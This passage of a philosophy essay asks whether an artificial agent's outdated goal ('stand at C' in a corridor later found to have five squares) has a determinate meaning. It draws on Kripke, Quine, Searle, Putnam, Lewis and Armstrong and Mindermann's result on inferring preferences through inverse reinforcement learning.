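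Several readers of Feser's article, including a former programmer, objected that one can open a computer, look at its circuits and work out what it will do with inputs it has never had. A more careful version of this objection comes from *individualist* theories of computation, on which a system's internal mechanism fixes which computation it performs. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that such a theory can easily explain computational errors. The objection is persuasive for a table with four entries. The agent looks up a letter and retrieves a number, and only a very determined sceptic would doubt that the entry for C is 1.

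Yet a determinate table can leave open what its symbols stand for. Another of Feser's readers described a circuit that turns the inputs 0101 and 1010 into 1111. Read as binary numbers, these are 5, 10 and 15, so the circuit may be adding. It may also be giving 1 in each position where at least one input has 1. Here a high voltage stands for 0 and a low one for 1. If we swap them, the inputs become 1010 and 0101, the output becomes 0000, and the circuit may be giving 1 only where both inputs have 1. Inspecting more of the circuit would rule out some of these functions, but it would not show which voltage stands for which digit. *Miscomputing Individualistically* similarly allows that a thinker's surroundings can affect the content of thoughts without affecting their computational structure.

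Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply the point to goals with the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may trust her cards and want to win the money, or she may trust Bob's confidence and want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering him. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. In one, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. Someone who read her program could tell what she wanted only if labels such as "cards" and "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. This is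 the symbol grounding problem, the old question of how symbols inside a system come to stand for things outside it.

The rest of the corridor agent's program does not settle which square C stands for. Besides the utility function, the program contains the agent's old model of the corridor, which specifies C's role precisely. If C stands for whichever square plays that role, it stands for no square in the actual corridor, because every way of placing the four letters there makes one of the agent's old beliefs false.

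The realist can appeal to the programmer's intention. A programmer who chose C for the door would say that the agent should go to square 3, and if the agent's goal takes its meaning from her intention, that settles the matter. This is a good answer, but it covers few cases. The programmer may have had no reason for favoring one square over the other, just as Arbital's diamond-makers had no view about carbon-14. Even if she had one, the deciding fact is about her mind, not the agent's code. Some agents, such as a believer who loses faith, also have no programmer.

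### Whether simplicity can supply the fact

Unlike addition, quus needs a special clause for numbers of 57 and above. In science a simpler hypothesis is usually better, so the woman might say that addition best explains her earlier answers.

Kripke thought that this misunderstands what simplicity can do. The course handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) explains his comparison with electrons. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they choose the hypothesis that most simply explains what they can observe. A higher being who could see electrons would not need to do this. People use simplicity to look for a fact that exists whether or not they find it. The sceptic has already put the woman in the higher being's position by granting her access to everything about her past. If she still can't find a fact that makes it addition, a preference for simple hypotheses will not create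 one.

Interpretationists reject the comparison. They hold that meaning addition consists in addition's being part of the best overall interpretation of what a person says and does, and that simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation good. On this view, the higher being would not look for meaning as something further, just as someone who has plotted a set of points does not look for a line of best fit hidden behind them. The line of best fit is whichever line has the least error, and there is a fact about which line that is. Interpretationists think that statements about meaning are true, not merely useful. The handout describes the view that they are merely useful as close to the sceptic's own.

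The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the American philosopher David Lewis as an interpretationist. He used a ranking of properties by their naturalness to argue that adding large numbers is going on as before, while quadding them is not. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke pointed out that people do not normally work out what they mean by looking for the simplest account of their past behaviour. An interpretationist might answer that people can know a statement is true without knowing what makes it true, but would then have to explain how they know it.

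For the corridor, a more pressing difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. The earlier agent's language contained two descriptions of C that are now useful, "two steps right of A" and "one step left of D". The second involves fewer steps, which slightly favours square 4. A language with words for all five squares favours square 3 instead, because "the middle square" is simpler than "the second from the right", which describes square 4. The old language had no use for the phrase "the middle square", because a corridor of four squares has none.

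An interpretationist may say that the new language is the right one because the corridor had five squares all along. The best interpretation of the old goal then depends on a description of the world that the agent did not have, which realists may welcome. But the agent could later discover something else and replace the five-square language too. Unless one language is best regardless of what anyone has discovered, the simplest reading of the old goal may change whenever the agent's ontology does.

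Kolmogorov complexity, a precise measure of simplicity from computer science, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It too is relative to a language. The measures for any two programming languages can differ by no more than a fixed limit, the length of a program that translates between them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this limit can be arbitrarily large. One could devise a language in which a favoured hypothesis is named "0" and all its rivals have extremely long names. The limit matters little when the objects are enormous, but the rival readings of "stand at C" differ by a few words at most.

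### Planners and rewards

The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that simplicity would not be enough to infer goals from behaviour, even if everyone agreed on a language. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and tries to infer a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each state according to how much they want it. The usual methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer how they plan as well as what they want.

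Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that a person follows a policy, and write it π. It gives an action for every state, so it amounts to a complete list of dispositions for one environment. They give the observer perfect knowledge of π and of the environment, which means that watching for longer would not help. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and produces a policy, and it contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if

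p(R) = π

Any reward function can appear in such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Surprisingly, some absurd pairs are about as simple as any, so the natural response of preferring simple pairs does not rule them out. Suppose the agent in the old corridor ends each trip when it reaches C. Its policy is to step right at A and B and left at D. The first row below gives the sensible explanation, and the other rows give Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs, applied to this policy.

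| Planner | Reward function | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | 1 for arriving at C, 0 otherwise | To reach C |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other | To take each of these steps for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other | To avoid every step that it takes |

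The proof is short. Start with the simplest pair that explains the behaviour, whichever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If c is the length of that extra code and K is Kolmogorov complexity, then for the first of them, which combines the indifferent planner p_π with a reward of zero,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

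The same holds for the other two. In any language in which these basic operations are short, c is small, and the degenerate pairs are at most c more complex than the simplest explanation. A similar argument shows that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost no complexity. If an agent can be explained as a good planner who wants to reach C, it can be explained almost as simply as a planner who wants to avoid C and always chooses the worst way to do so.

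For human beings, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the exact size of every bias, whereas the degenerate pairs need only the policy. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with examples but do not claim to have proved it. It does not apply to the corridor agent, whose planning is so simple that all four rows of the table are short.

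People nevertheless judge one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly others pursue it, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and think a machine would need some of them too. One approach they found promising starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit people's systematic mistakes. They also warn that the assumptions vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, people changed their minds about which choice in a gamble was rational.

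The theorem concerns what an observer can infer about the old goal from a policy, so it doesn't show that the agent had no goal beyond its policy. That conclusion would need something like Quine's premise that behaviour is all there is to be right or wrong about. A realist can also point out that most of the absurd explanations are false of the corridor agent, for reasons anyone can check. Its program contains a utility function and a procedure that searches for ways to reach states with high numbers, and an agent that produced the same steps whatever the reward would need neither. An interpretationist who cannot look inside may reach the same verdict by defining the best interpretation as one that assumes the agent is nearly rational.

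Neither reply helps with squares 3 and 4. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer describes the environment in the same terms as the person being observed, but someone who knows about the fifth square describes the corridor differently from the earlier agent. This observer can treat the agent's outdated ontology as one more defect in its planning. Let d be the agent's actual planner, which works with the four old letters, and let ψ be a map that assigns a real square to each letter. A new planner can then accept utility functions over the five squares, use ψ to convert them to the old letters and pass the result to d:

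d_ψ(V) = d(V∘ψ)

Suppose ψ assigns squares 1, 2, 3 and 5 to A, B, C and D, and V gives 1 to square 3 and 0 to the others. Converting V to the old letters gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the stored utility function, so the new planner produces exactly what the agent did. On this explanation, the agent wanted to stand in square 3 and overlooked a square between C and D. Suppose instead that ψ assigns squares 1, 2, 4 and 5, and V gives 1 to square 4 and 0 to the others. The conversion again gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and the behaviour is the same, but on this explanation the agent wanted to stand in square 4 and overlooked a square between B and C.

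The two explanations are the same length, and in both the agent plans well except that it overlooks one square. Inspecting the machine will not show which explanation is correct, because d and the stored table are the same in both. The explanations differ only in ψ, the observer's account of what the letters stood for, which is not in the agent's memory.

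## Whether self-knowledge and memory settle the matter

An outside observer has to guess what the agent's letters stood for, but people don't seem to guess what their own words mean. A woman who says there is a rabbit in the garden doesn't watch her own behaviour to find out whether she is talking about a rabbit or only part of one. If she knows this, there is a fact about what she means, and Quine's argument must contain a mistake. An agent that remembers its old goal might know in the same way which square it meant.

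### Searle's argument from one's own case

Searle's *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) starts from Quine's behaviourism about meaning. A behaviourist of this kind can admit that mental states exist but gives them no part in a theory of meaning (*Objections to Quine and Davidson*, course handout, 2020).

If meaning is only a pattern of stimulus and response, nothing distinguishes meaning rabbit from meaning rabbit part. Quine accepted this conclusion even about himself. Searle replied that each of us knows it to be false. A speaker who means rabbit knows that she does not mean rabbit part, even if the same stimuli would prompt her to use either expression. Since the conclusion follows from Quine's premises, Searle argued that at least one of them must be false, and he took it to be behaviourism.

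This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it. Searle accepted the derivation, so showing that it is valid does not help a defender of Quine. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine also accepted the derivation but denied that it reduces behaviourism to absurdity.

Searle also thought that if the thesis were true, nobody could understand it. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, quotes him as arguing that people who are told there is no fact about whether "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" is the right translation must already recognize a real difference between the two English expressions. Otherwise they would not know what the supposed choice was.

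Searle used an example to argue against Quine's comparison of reference with motion. John says in English, "There's a rabbit there." Henri translates this into French as a remark about a stage of a rabbit, and Pierre translates it as a remark about a part of one. Once we have said whether we are measuring a car's speed relative to the road or to a passing truck, no question remains about how fast it is going. But after we have said which translation manual each Frenchman uses, we can still ask what John meant. Searle's answer is that John meant a rabbit and both Frenchmen translated him badly.

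The handout objects that this example is too easy. The French words for "stage" and "part" already have accepted English translations, so Henri and Pierre naturally look incompetent. Quine had to imagine an unknown language because indeterminacy is harder to demonstrate than this example suggests. The handout also argues that Searle underrates how strange relative motion is. A driver whose speed is 5 miles an hour in one frame of reference and 0 in another cannot insist that he just knows his speed is 25.

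I don't think the example of the driver helps Quine much. We can reject the driver's conviction on the basis of physics, without relying on any view about drivers, but the reason for rejecting John's conviction is the behaviourism that Searle disputes. If accepted translations are only habits, as Quine held, he has to say that Henri and Pierre have broken with custom but missed no fact. Many people will find that as hard to believe as Searle did.

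### What introspection can supply

Part of Searle's argument depends on a stronger claim than Quine needed. Pagès (1995), in *Sobre la intel·ligibilitat de la tesi quineana de la indeterminació*, distinguishes two ways to understand the claim that there is no difference between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit part. Either both expressions have the same meaning, or they have different meanings but nothing settles which meaning belongs to which expression. Quine's argument supports only the second, weaker claim. English speakers will agree that all rabbits are animals and deny that all undetached rabbit parts are, so even a behaviourist can tell that the expressions differ in meaning.

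This answers the complaint that nobody could understand the thesis. It is less effective against Searle's main point, because he could also claim to know which of the two meanings his word "rabbit" has. Pagès accepts that the thesis remains counterintuitive, but adds that anyone who rejects it for that reason alone should also reject behaviourism and try to construct another theory of meaning.

In *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, McGinn draws a related distinction between a word having an indeterminate meaning, as "bald" does, and its being unsettled which of several meanings a word expresses. McGinn argues that in the second case the meanings themselves must be determinate. The agent's situation is of this second kind. "Two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" are both definite, and each picks out one square in the corridor of five. The agent wants to know which of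 them, if either, "C" expressed.

In *Must We Know What We Mean?*, Cheng (2005) also argues that Quine can allow people to know what they mean. Cheng divides the indeterminacy thesis into an immanent and a transcendent version, and concludes that it remains tenable even if Searle is right about self-knowledge. Quine called a notion immanent if it is defined for a particular language, and transcendent if it applies to languages in general. In those terms, a speaker might know within English that "rabbit" means rabbit, while no fact independent of any particular language makes this the only correct account of her word. This is close to McGee's view that the meaning of "refer" guarantees that we refer to rabbits when we say "rabbit".

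According to Gregory, when Searle looks inward he observes only his own disposition to translate his words homophonically. Searle is so used to pairing "rabbit" with "rabbit" that no other pairing occurs to him, and he mistakes this ease for awareness of a determinate meaning. Translating all of one's English into different English would be possible but extremely tedious, so nobody does it. Gregory does not deny that Searle knows what he means, but he thinks this is only knowledge of how to use the word effectively.

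He illustrates effective use with two linguists who have worked on opposite sides of a village and written different manuals. They talk to the same villager around a campfire, and all three enjoy the conversation. But when the linguists compare notes, one thinks it was about religion and the other thinks it was about particle physics. Both manuals worked, and in Gregory's view there is no further fact about which was correct.

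He argues that people ask about meaning when communication breaks down. Someone who asks what a word means wants other words to replace it, and the problem is solved once everyone can carry on. An ontological crisis is a breakdown of this kind. The agent can no longer use "C", and it could replace it with either "the square two steps from the left end" or "the square one step from the right end". Either replacement would let it walk to a square and stop, so effectiveness does not favour one over the other. But the two replacements lead to different squares, whereas the linguists' manuals never led to a disagreement at the campfire.

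Gregory has shown that a behaviourist can predict what Searle will say about his own case. A speaker who had only a disposition to translate homophonically would insist just as firmly that "rabbit" means rabbit. It doesn't follow that Searle has nothing more than this disposition. He could reply that Gregory has explained why people say they know what they mean but has left out their awareness of meaning it. Neither side can settle this by introspecting more carefully, because each can explain what introspection will reveal.

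### Authority without hidden meanings

Simon Blackburn proposed a compromise in 1984. He thought that indeterminacy may trouble an outsider who has only physical facts to go on, but that it does not arise for speakers using their own language. When he says that rabbits are good to eat, he knows what he is referring to.

Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, argues that Quine cannot accept this restriction. Foreign speakers have a home language too, so their words would also have determinate meanings, and indeterminacy would turn into underdetermination. Quine had accused the linguist Noam Chomsky of confusing the two in just this way. Quine also held that we can speak of meanings only if we can say when two expressions have the same meaning, so the question of translation arises even within one's own language.

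For these reasons, a follower of Quine has to reject Blackburn's compromise, but nobody else does. Searle would be happy to conclude that translation is only underdetermined.

But Hossein Khani agrees with the critics that Quine owes some account of first-person authority, the special standing people have when they say what they themselves mean or think. He takes one from P. F. Strawson, on which we apply "means that" to other people on the basis of what they say and do, but to ourselves without observing anything, whereas we use the same kind of evidence to find out our own weight as other people's. Anyone who has learned the expression "means that" has learned to use it in both ways. A speaker's statements about her own meaning therefore count as correct by default, although someone who got them badly wrong often enough would no longer count as a competent speaker.

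This account requires only a community that agrees in its use of words and trains its members to speak about themselves in this way. The speaker does not need a hidden meaning to inspect, so Quine could accept first-person authority and keep indeterminacy.

The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose essays on the subject include *First Person Authority* (1984) and *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), thought that Strawson had described first-person authority without explaining it. He argued that it would be odd to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. He also worried that "means that" would be ambiguous if we applied it to ourselves on one basis and to others on another. Hossein Khani replies that a single rule can be complicated, so a word does not acquire a second meaning just because its rule treats the speaker differently from everyone else.

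Davidson's own explanation starts from what makes interpretation possible. An interpreter has to work out from evidence what a speaker's words mean, and may get them wrong, but the speaker does not learn her own meaning this way. Asked when her sentence "Rabbits are good to eat" is true, she can do no better than answer that it is true if rabbits are good to eat. She may be wrong about rabbits, but she cannot be wrong most of the time about what her words mean, because they get their meaning from how she regularly uses them. If she did not generally know what she meant, an interpreter would have nothing to interpret, so treating her as a speaker includes presuming that she knows.

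Unlike Quine, Davidson thought facts about beliefs and meanings were as real as facts about physical objects. But *Objections to Quine and Davidson* points out that he agreed with Quine that reference is inscrutable. So even on his view, a speaker can have authority about what she means without there being a unique fact about what each of her words refers to. The earlier agent had this authority. It knew that "I am at C" was true when it was at C, and no interpreter could have known this better.

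After the crisis, the agent has to say which of five squares "C" referred to. It no longer uses "C" in the regular way that, on Davidson's account, gave the word its meaning, so the presumption that speakers know what they mean does not automatically apply.

### Slow switching

Philosophers usually claim first-person authority only for present thoughts and words. In ordinary conversation, it also covers the recent past. If a woman says "Let's meet at the bank" and a friend asks a minute later which bank she meant, she can answer "the river bank" without consulting evidence, and her friend will believe her. Ten years later, she may have forgotten which one she meant. Philosophers have also found a more puzzling way to lose track of what one meant, without ordinary forgetting.

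McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, imagines a mad scientist who manipulates a speaker's brain so that "rabbit" means rabbit at one moment and undetached rabbit part at the next. Her assent to "rabbit" stays the same, so no observer would notice. In slow switching, the change comes from her surroundings instead. Suppose someone moves her in her sleep to a planet exactly like Earth, except that its rivers and taps are filled with a different substance that looks and tastes like water. On theories that let the environment help fix what words mean, her word "water" still refers to water when she wakes up, but comes to refer to the local liquid after she has lived there long enough. She notices no change, because everything looks and feels the same to her.

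The American philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1988 that she nevertheless knows what she is thinking at each moment. When she thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", this thought contains the thought it is about, that water is wet. If her surroundings change the content of one, they change the content of the other too, so the two always match.

Boghossian used memory to raise a problem for this view in 1989. Suppose someone tells the woman that such switches have taken place, but not when. She cannot say whether she was thinking about water or about the other liquid on a certain day last year. Boghossian took it to be a platitude that if a person knew something earlier and now remembers everything she knew then, she still knows it. The woman's memory is not at fault, so it seems to follow that she did not know what she was thinking even on the day itself.

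One could question the platitude. People sometimes lose knowledge without forgetting anything, because they learn of a possibility they cannot rule out. The woman may have known what she was thinking until someone told her about the switches.

Burge replied in 1998 that Boghossian had the wrong picture of memory. Memory usually preserves a thought with its content, through a causal connection to the original thinking, so we don't have to look back at the thought and identify it. Pronouns work in roughly the same way. In "Anna bought a boat and sold it", "it" refers to whatever "a boat" introduced, and a listener doesn't have to identify the boat again. Long calculations depend on this kind of memory, since we carry a result from one step to the next without checking each time that we still mean the same thing by it.

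So when the woman remembers wanting a glass of water on Earth, her memory can be about water, even though her word "water" now refers to another liquid. She doesn't need to be able to tell the two liquids apart. Someone sympathetic to Boghossian may answer that we asked her which liquid she wanted, and she still can't tell us.

### A distinction the agent never drew

Suppose first that the agent undergoes a slow switch. While it is asleep, someone moves it from one corridor of four squares to an exact duplicate, and in time "C" comes to refer to a square in the duplicate. If Burge is right, the agent's memory of its old goal is still about the third square of the first corridor. There was a fact about what "C" referred to before the move, and memory preserves that reference whether or not the agent can tell the corridors apart.

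An agent can have an ontological crisis without moving. The agent here has stayed in one corridor and learned that the corridor has five squares. Burge's account still applies, but it doesn't tell us what content there was to preserve. If something had made "C" refer to square 4, the agent's memory of wanting to stand at C is a memory of wanting to stand in square 4. If nothing had settled what "C" referred to, memory preserves a goal that is as unsettled as it was before.

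By Boghossian's platitude, the agent never knew whether C was square 3 or square 4, since it has forgotten nothing and doesn't know now. This conclusion is much easier to accept than the corresponding one about water, because the earlier agent believed there were only four squares, and it would be surprising if it had known which of five it wanted. It did know that it wanted to stand at C, and it still remembers that.

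A realist will object that people often mean something about cases they have not considered. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 1004 after 1000, and the teacher protests that he meant the pupil to write 1002. The teacher had never thought about that step, but unless we share the doubts of Kripke's sceptic, we will agree that he did mean this. Similarly, even if the agent had never thought about a fifth square, that does not show that its goal left the matter open.

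The objection is correct, but the teacher remembers the instruction "add 2", and 1002 follows from it. The agent remembers "stand at C" and the beliefs that C is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but it doesn't follow from these which belief to give up when the two conflict.

Searle's argument would have to change to cover such a case. His speaker knows that she means rabbit and not rabbit part. The corresponding premise for the agent would be that it knew it meant "two steps from the left end" and not "one step from the right end", or the reverse. The earlier agent understood both descriptions and could tell them apart, as an English speaker can tell "rabbit" from "rabbit part". But if asked which it meant by "C", it would probably have answered that it meant both, because both describe the same square, whereas an English speaker would not say that "rabbit" means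 both a whole rabbit and a part of one.

The agent's answer may have been a complete and accurate report of its goal, so it need not have come from a failure of self-knowledge. Searle's argument would work only if the earlier agent had been aware of wanting one description satisfied even if the other was not, and memory had preserved that awareness. An agent that chose C for the view from a window may meet both conditions, but one that had only "stand at C" in mind does not.

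The believer who has lost faith is better placed. Suppose she used to help her neighbours to please a god. Someone who cared about the neighbours for their own sake might have behaved the same way, so an observer could not easily tell the two goals apart. But she could tell them apart at the time, and she remembers which was hers. If someone now proposes that she had wanted to be kind all along, she can reject this as false, whatever a bridge map would imply. Searle's appeal to self-knowledge is most convincing in cases like hers, where the agent could always distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour.

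If Searle's argument succeeded, it would still remove Quine's general reason for thinking that there can be no fact about meaning beyond behaviour. A realist could then hold that, in the corridor, "C" had referred to square 4 although the agent would have said "Both". But that fact would have to depend on something other than what the agent knew about its own mind, such as the agent's causal connections with the corridor.

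## Whether the world fixed what the old goal was about

A goal can be about something that its owner cannot yet describe. Nobody in 1750 knew that water is H₂O, but people who wanted water then seem to have wanted H₂O. The agent didn't know about the fifth square, and it would have said that "C" meant both "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end". But if an agent's surroundings help determine what its goals are about, neither fact shows that its old goal was indeterminate. The corridor could have determined which square was C long before the agent knew there was a choice.

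### Water before chemistry

The planet in the slow-switching story comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973), who called it Twin Earth and its liquid XYZ, short for a long chemical formula. The first visitors from Earth would assume that "water" means the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid.

Putnam (1975) used the example in *The meaning of ‘meaning’* to argue that a speaker's state of mind does not fix what her words apply to. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, he moved the story back to 1750 and imagined one speaker on each planet, both in the same psychological state. He held that "water" already applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, although scientists would not discover the difference for about fifty years.

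A word can apply to something definite even when nobody can say what that thing is. Suppose a speaker points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She applies the word to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what people usually call water and not gin. Two samples are the same liquid if they share an underlying nature, which chemists can discover later. What the word applies to therefore depends on the sample, the speaker's intention to name a liquid, and the liquid's underlying nature.

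Kripke defended a similar view in lectures in 1970. He argued that people could discover that gold isn't yellow, if some trick of the light had always deceived them. He also argued that fool's gold is not gold, however similar the two look. On his account, a name passes from one speaker to the next, each intending to use it as the previous one did, so a speaker may know almost nothing about the thing she refers to. Philosophers call accounts of this kind causal theories of reference.

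A University of Washington course handout points out that Putnam's whole argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Someone could say instead that water comes in two varieties, one on each planet. A causal theorist can reply that people already defer to a substance's underlying nature in ordinary life. A customer who learns that her ring is fool's gold asks for a refund because she concludes that the ring isn't gold, rather than that gold comes in two varieties.

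The reference of a word may not settle what its user wanted. On Putnam's account, a thirsty traveller from Earth who asks for water on Twin Earth is asking for something the planet doesn't have. If XYZ quenches her thirst just as well, she won't feel cheated when she learns its formula, whereas a chemist who wanted water for her collection would. Both women used "water" to refer to H₂O, but only the chemist failed to get what she wanted. An artificial agent whose utility function contains the word may have no underlying desire such as thirst, in which case the word's reference matters more.

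### The square the agent stood in

A causal theorist will say that "C" names the square the agent was in contact with when it started to use the letter. Suppose that it took two steps from the left end, stopped in square 3, and stored "C" as a name for that square. The agent also believed that this square was one step from the right end, but it was wrong, just as someone can be wrong about the colour of gold. If it later came from the right and stopped in square 4, it mistakenly thought that it was back at C.

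On this answer, the first trip settles the reference, and the agent can be wrong about every later one. It therefore doesn't matter how many trips succeeded under each interpretation, or what the agent would have said if someone had shown it the fifth square.

But the answer requires that the agent named a particular place, and the agent in the corridor probably didn't. It had the letter C in its model before it went anywhere, and it recognised a square as C by its position. So at its first stop, it applied a letter that already had a role. An agent that had always stayed at the left end would have had the same goal without any contact with squares 3 or 4.

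The agent may also have got the letter "C" from a programmer who stood in the corridor and pointed at a square. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, distinguish two ways in which a word can borrow its meaning from someone else's use. In semantic deference, the borrowing is part of the meaning. "C" would mean "the square that my programmer picked out", so the agent's goal would be partly about her. In metasemantic deference, the programmer's use would explain why "C" refers to a certain square, but she would not be part of what "C" means, so the agent's goal would simply be about square 3.

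Cappelen and Dever also argue that what fixes the content of an artificial system's states may differ from what fixes the content of human words. An output that reads "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk. So a realist can't assume that a letter in a table gets its content the way "water" does. Putnam and Kripke relied on judgements about how people use words, and nobody has comparable judgements about the corridor agent.

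### Samples with too many kinds, or too few

Even when an agent has been in contact with a sample, the contact doesn't determine which feature of the sample counts. The water in a glass is H₂O, but it is also a liquid, a drink, a compound of hydrogen and something from the local tap, so someone who points at it points at an instance of each. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker must have named the sample *as* one of these things in particular.

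One reply is that the speaker has a general category in mind, such as "liquid" or "animal", and the world determines which liquid or animal she refers to. Reference then depends partly on the speaker's thoughts again, so it matters how she introduced the word. If the agent that believed in a heat fluid used "heat" for whatever makes thermometers rise, the word referred to molecular motion all along. If it used the word for a fluid that flows out of hot bodies, the word referred to nothing, as with the believer whose god does not exist. An agent that wanted a warm room would be more likely to use the word in the first way, since it could check the thermometer without relying on a theory about fluids.

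Another reply is that speakers apply a word to many samples. They use "water" for what they find in rain, ponds and wells, so the word can't mean only what comes from the local tap. They refuse to use it for milk, so it can't mean drinks in general. More samples narrow the possible meanings but never reduce them to one, since any finite collection of things belongs to many kinds at once.

Jade raises the opposite difficulty, because its samples turned out to have no single underlying nature. Some are jadeite and others are nephrite, two minerals with different chemical compositions. The usual reply is that "jade" applied to both minerals before anyone could tell them apart, so a collector who wanted jade wanted a piece of either. One could treat "C" the same way if the agent had made some trips from each end and stopped in both square 3 and square 4. Both squares would then satisfy its old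 goal equally, and the new utility function would be (0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

That is a possible answer, but it fits jade better than the corridor. A collector doesn't need an opinion about whether jade is one mineral or two, but the agent was certain that C was one square. One could also say that the word applied to whichever kind most of the samples belonged to, or that it failed to refer. The samples don't determine which of these answers is right.

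### Lewis's ranking of properties

Lewis answered the qua problem by holding that some candidates make better referents than others, and this does not depend on what the speaker has in mind. He could not object to Quine that undetached rabbit parts are unreal, because in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he counted among things "all the gerrymandered wholes and undemarcated parts" that the most permissive theory of parts allows.

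According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis thought that some properties, because they are more natural, are objectively more eligible for reference than rivals that fit equally well in purely formal respects. On his view, the correct interpretation best combines naturalness in the properties it assigns with fit to what speakers say and do. The perfectly natural properties are fundamental ones, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these must be.

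This rules out many perverse interpretations. "Everything except the third square" takes longer to define than "the third square", so the ordinary reading is preferred, although both fit everything the neighbour says. "H₂O" is likewise preferred to "H₂O until 1750 and XYZ afterwards". In a 1984 paper, Lewis defended the idea against Putnam, who had come to think that any such constraint is just more theory whose words someone could reinterpret. Lewis answered that the constraint is naturalness itself, not a theory of naturalness, so reinterpreting the word "natural" makes no difference.

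Lewis's ranking has one clear advantage over simplicity when interpreting an agent's past goals, because the ranking is a feature of the world, while simplicity varies with the language used to measure it. If the ranking exists, it was the same before and after the agent discovered the fifth square, and no later discovery will change what the goal meant.

However, the philosopher Robert Williams argued in 2007 that naturalness can favour absurd interpretations. Logicians can show that any consistent theory is true on some interpretation in which all its words are about numbers. On such an interpretation, "rabbit" applies to certain numbers, specified by a mathematical definition. That definition may well be shorter than a definition of "rabbit" in the ordinary sense in terms of particles and charges, which would be immensely long. If mathematical notions count as natural and shorter definitions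 make an interpretation more natural, people may have been talking about numbers all along.

*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) considers three repairs: macronaturalism, comparative naturalism and parochial eligibility. Macronaturalism gives large-scale properties, such as being a rabbit, their own naturalness, so they don't need definitions in terms of particles. Comparative naturalism starts from a ranking of properties by naturalness instead of calculating it from the length of definitions. Parochial eligibility ties the ranking to standards local to interpreters. The abstract of the published version (2015) describes Lewis's own use of naturalness as having implausible commitments.

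Macronaturalism would secure rabbits as the referent of "rabbit", but it requires a long list of basic facts about which large-scale properties are natural. Parochial eligibility requires fewer basic facts, but its ranking depends on the agent's standards, which may change along with the agent's ontology, so it loses the feature that made the ranking attractive to a realist. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) goes further and looks for versions of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that don't use natural properties at all.

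None of these repairs would separate squares 3 and 4. Square 3 is two steps from one end and square 4 is one step from the other, and both relations are about as natural as a relation in a corridor can be. An advocate of naturalness should accept the tie, because naturalness can decide between candidates only when one is more natural than the other.

McGinn tries to do without a ranking. He thinks people may assume that meanings stay the same over time and between speakers unless something suggests otherwise, just as physicists assume that electrons and protons don't exchange charges from one moment to the next. This is a good reason to ignore the suggestion that "rabbit" used to mean something peculiar. But the agent in the corridor has evidence of a problem, and the presumption supports squares 3 and 4 equally, since each keeps one of the old distances.

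The same thing can happen with moral goals. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two hypothetical people who both have a strict rule against coercion and who come to think of a mind as a group of smaller agents. They wonder whether one part of a mind is coercing the others when it pressures them, for example by causing strong guilt. One decides that the rule covers only other people, while the other decides that it also covers the parts of her own mind and stops forcing herself to do things. They began with very similar values and learned the same thing, and it is not clear that either is making a mistake. "Coercion between people" and "coercion between agents of any size" both look like natural extensions of the rule.

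### Values that depend on hidden variables

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar problem from the theory of rational agents. Agents infer most of what they care about and never observe it directly. Statisticians call such things latent variables. Examples include the temperature of a room, the position of a distant object and the happiness of a stranger. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, although she will never find out whether that is true. Her utility function depends on the friend's actual condition, not on her estimate of it.

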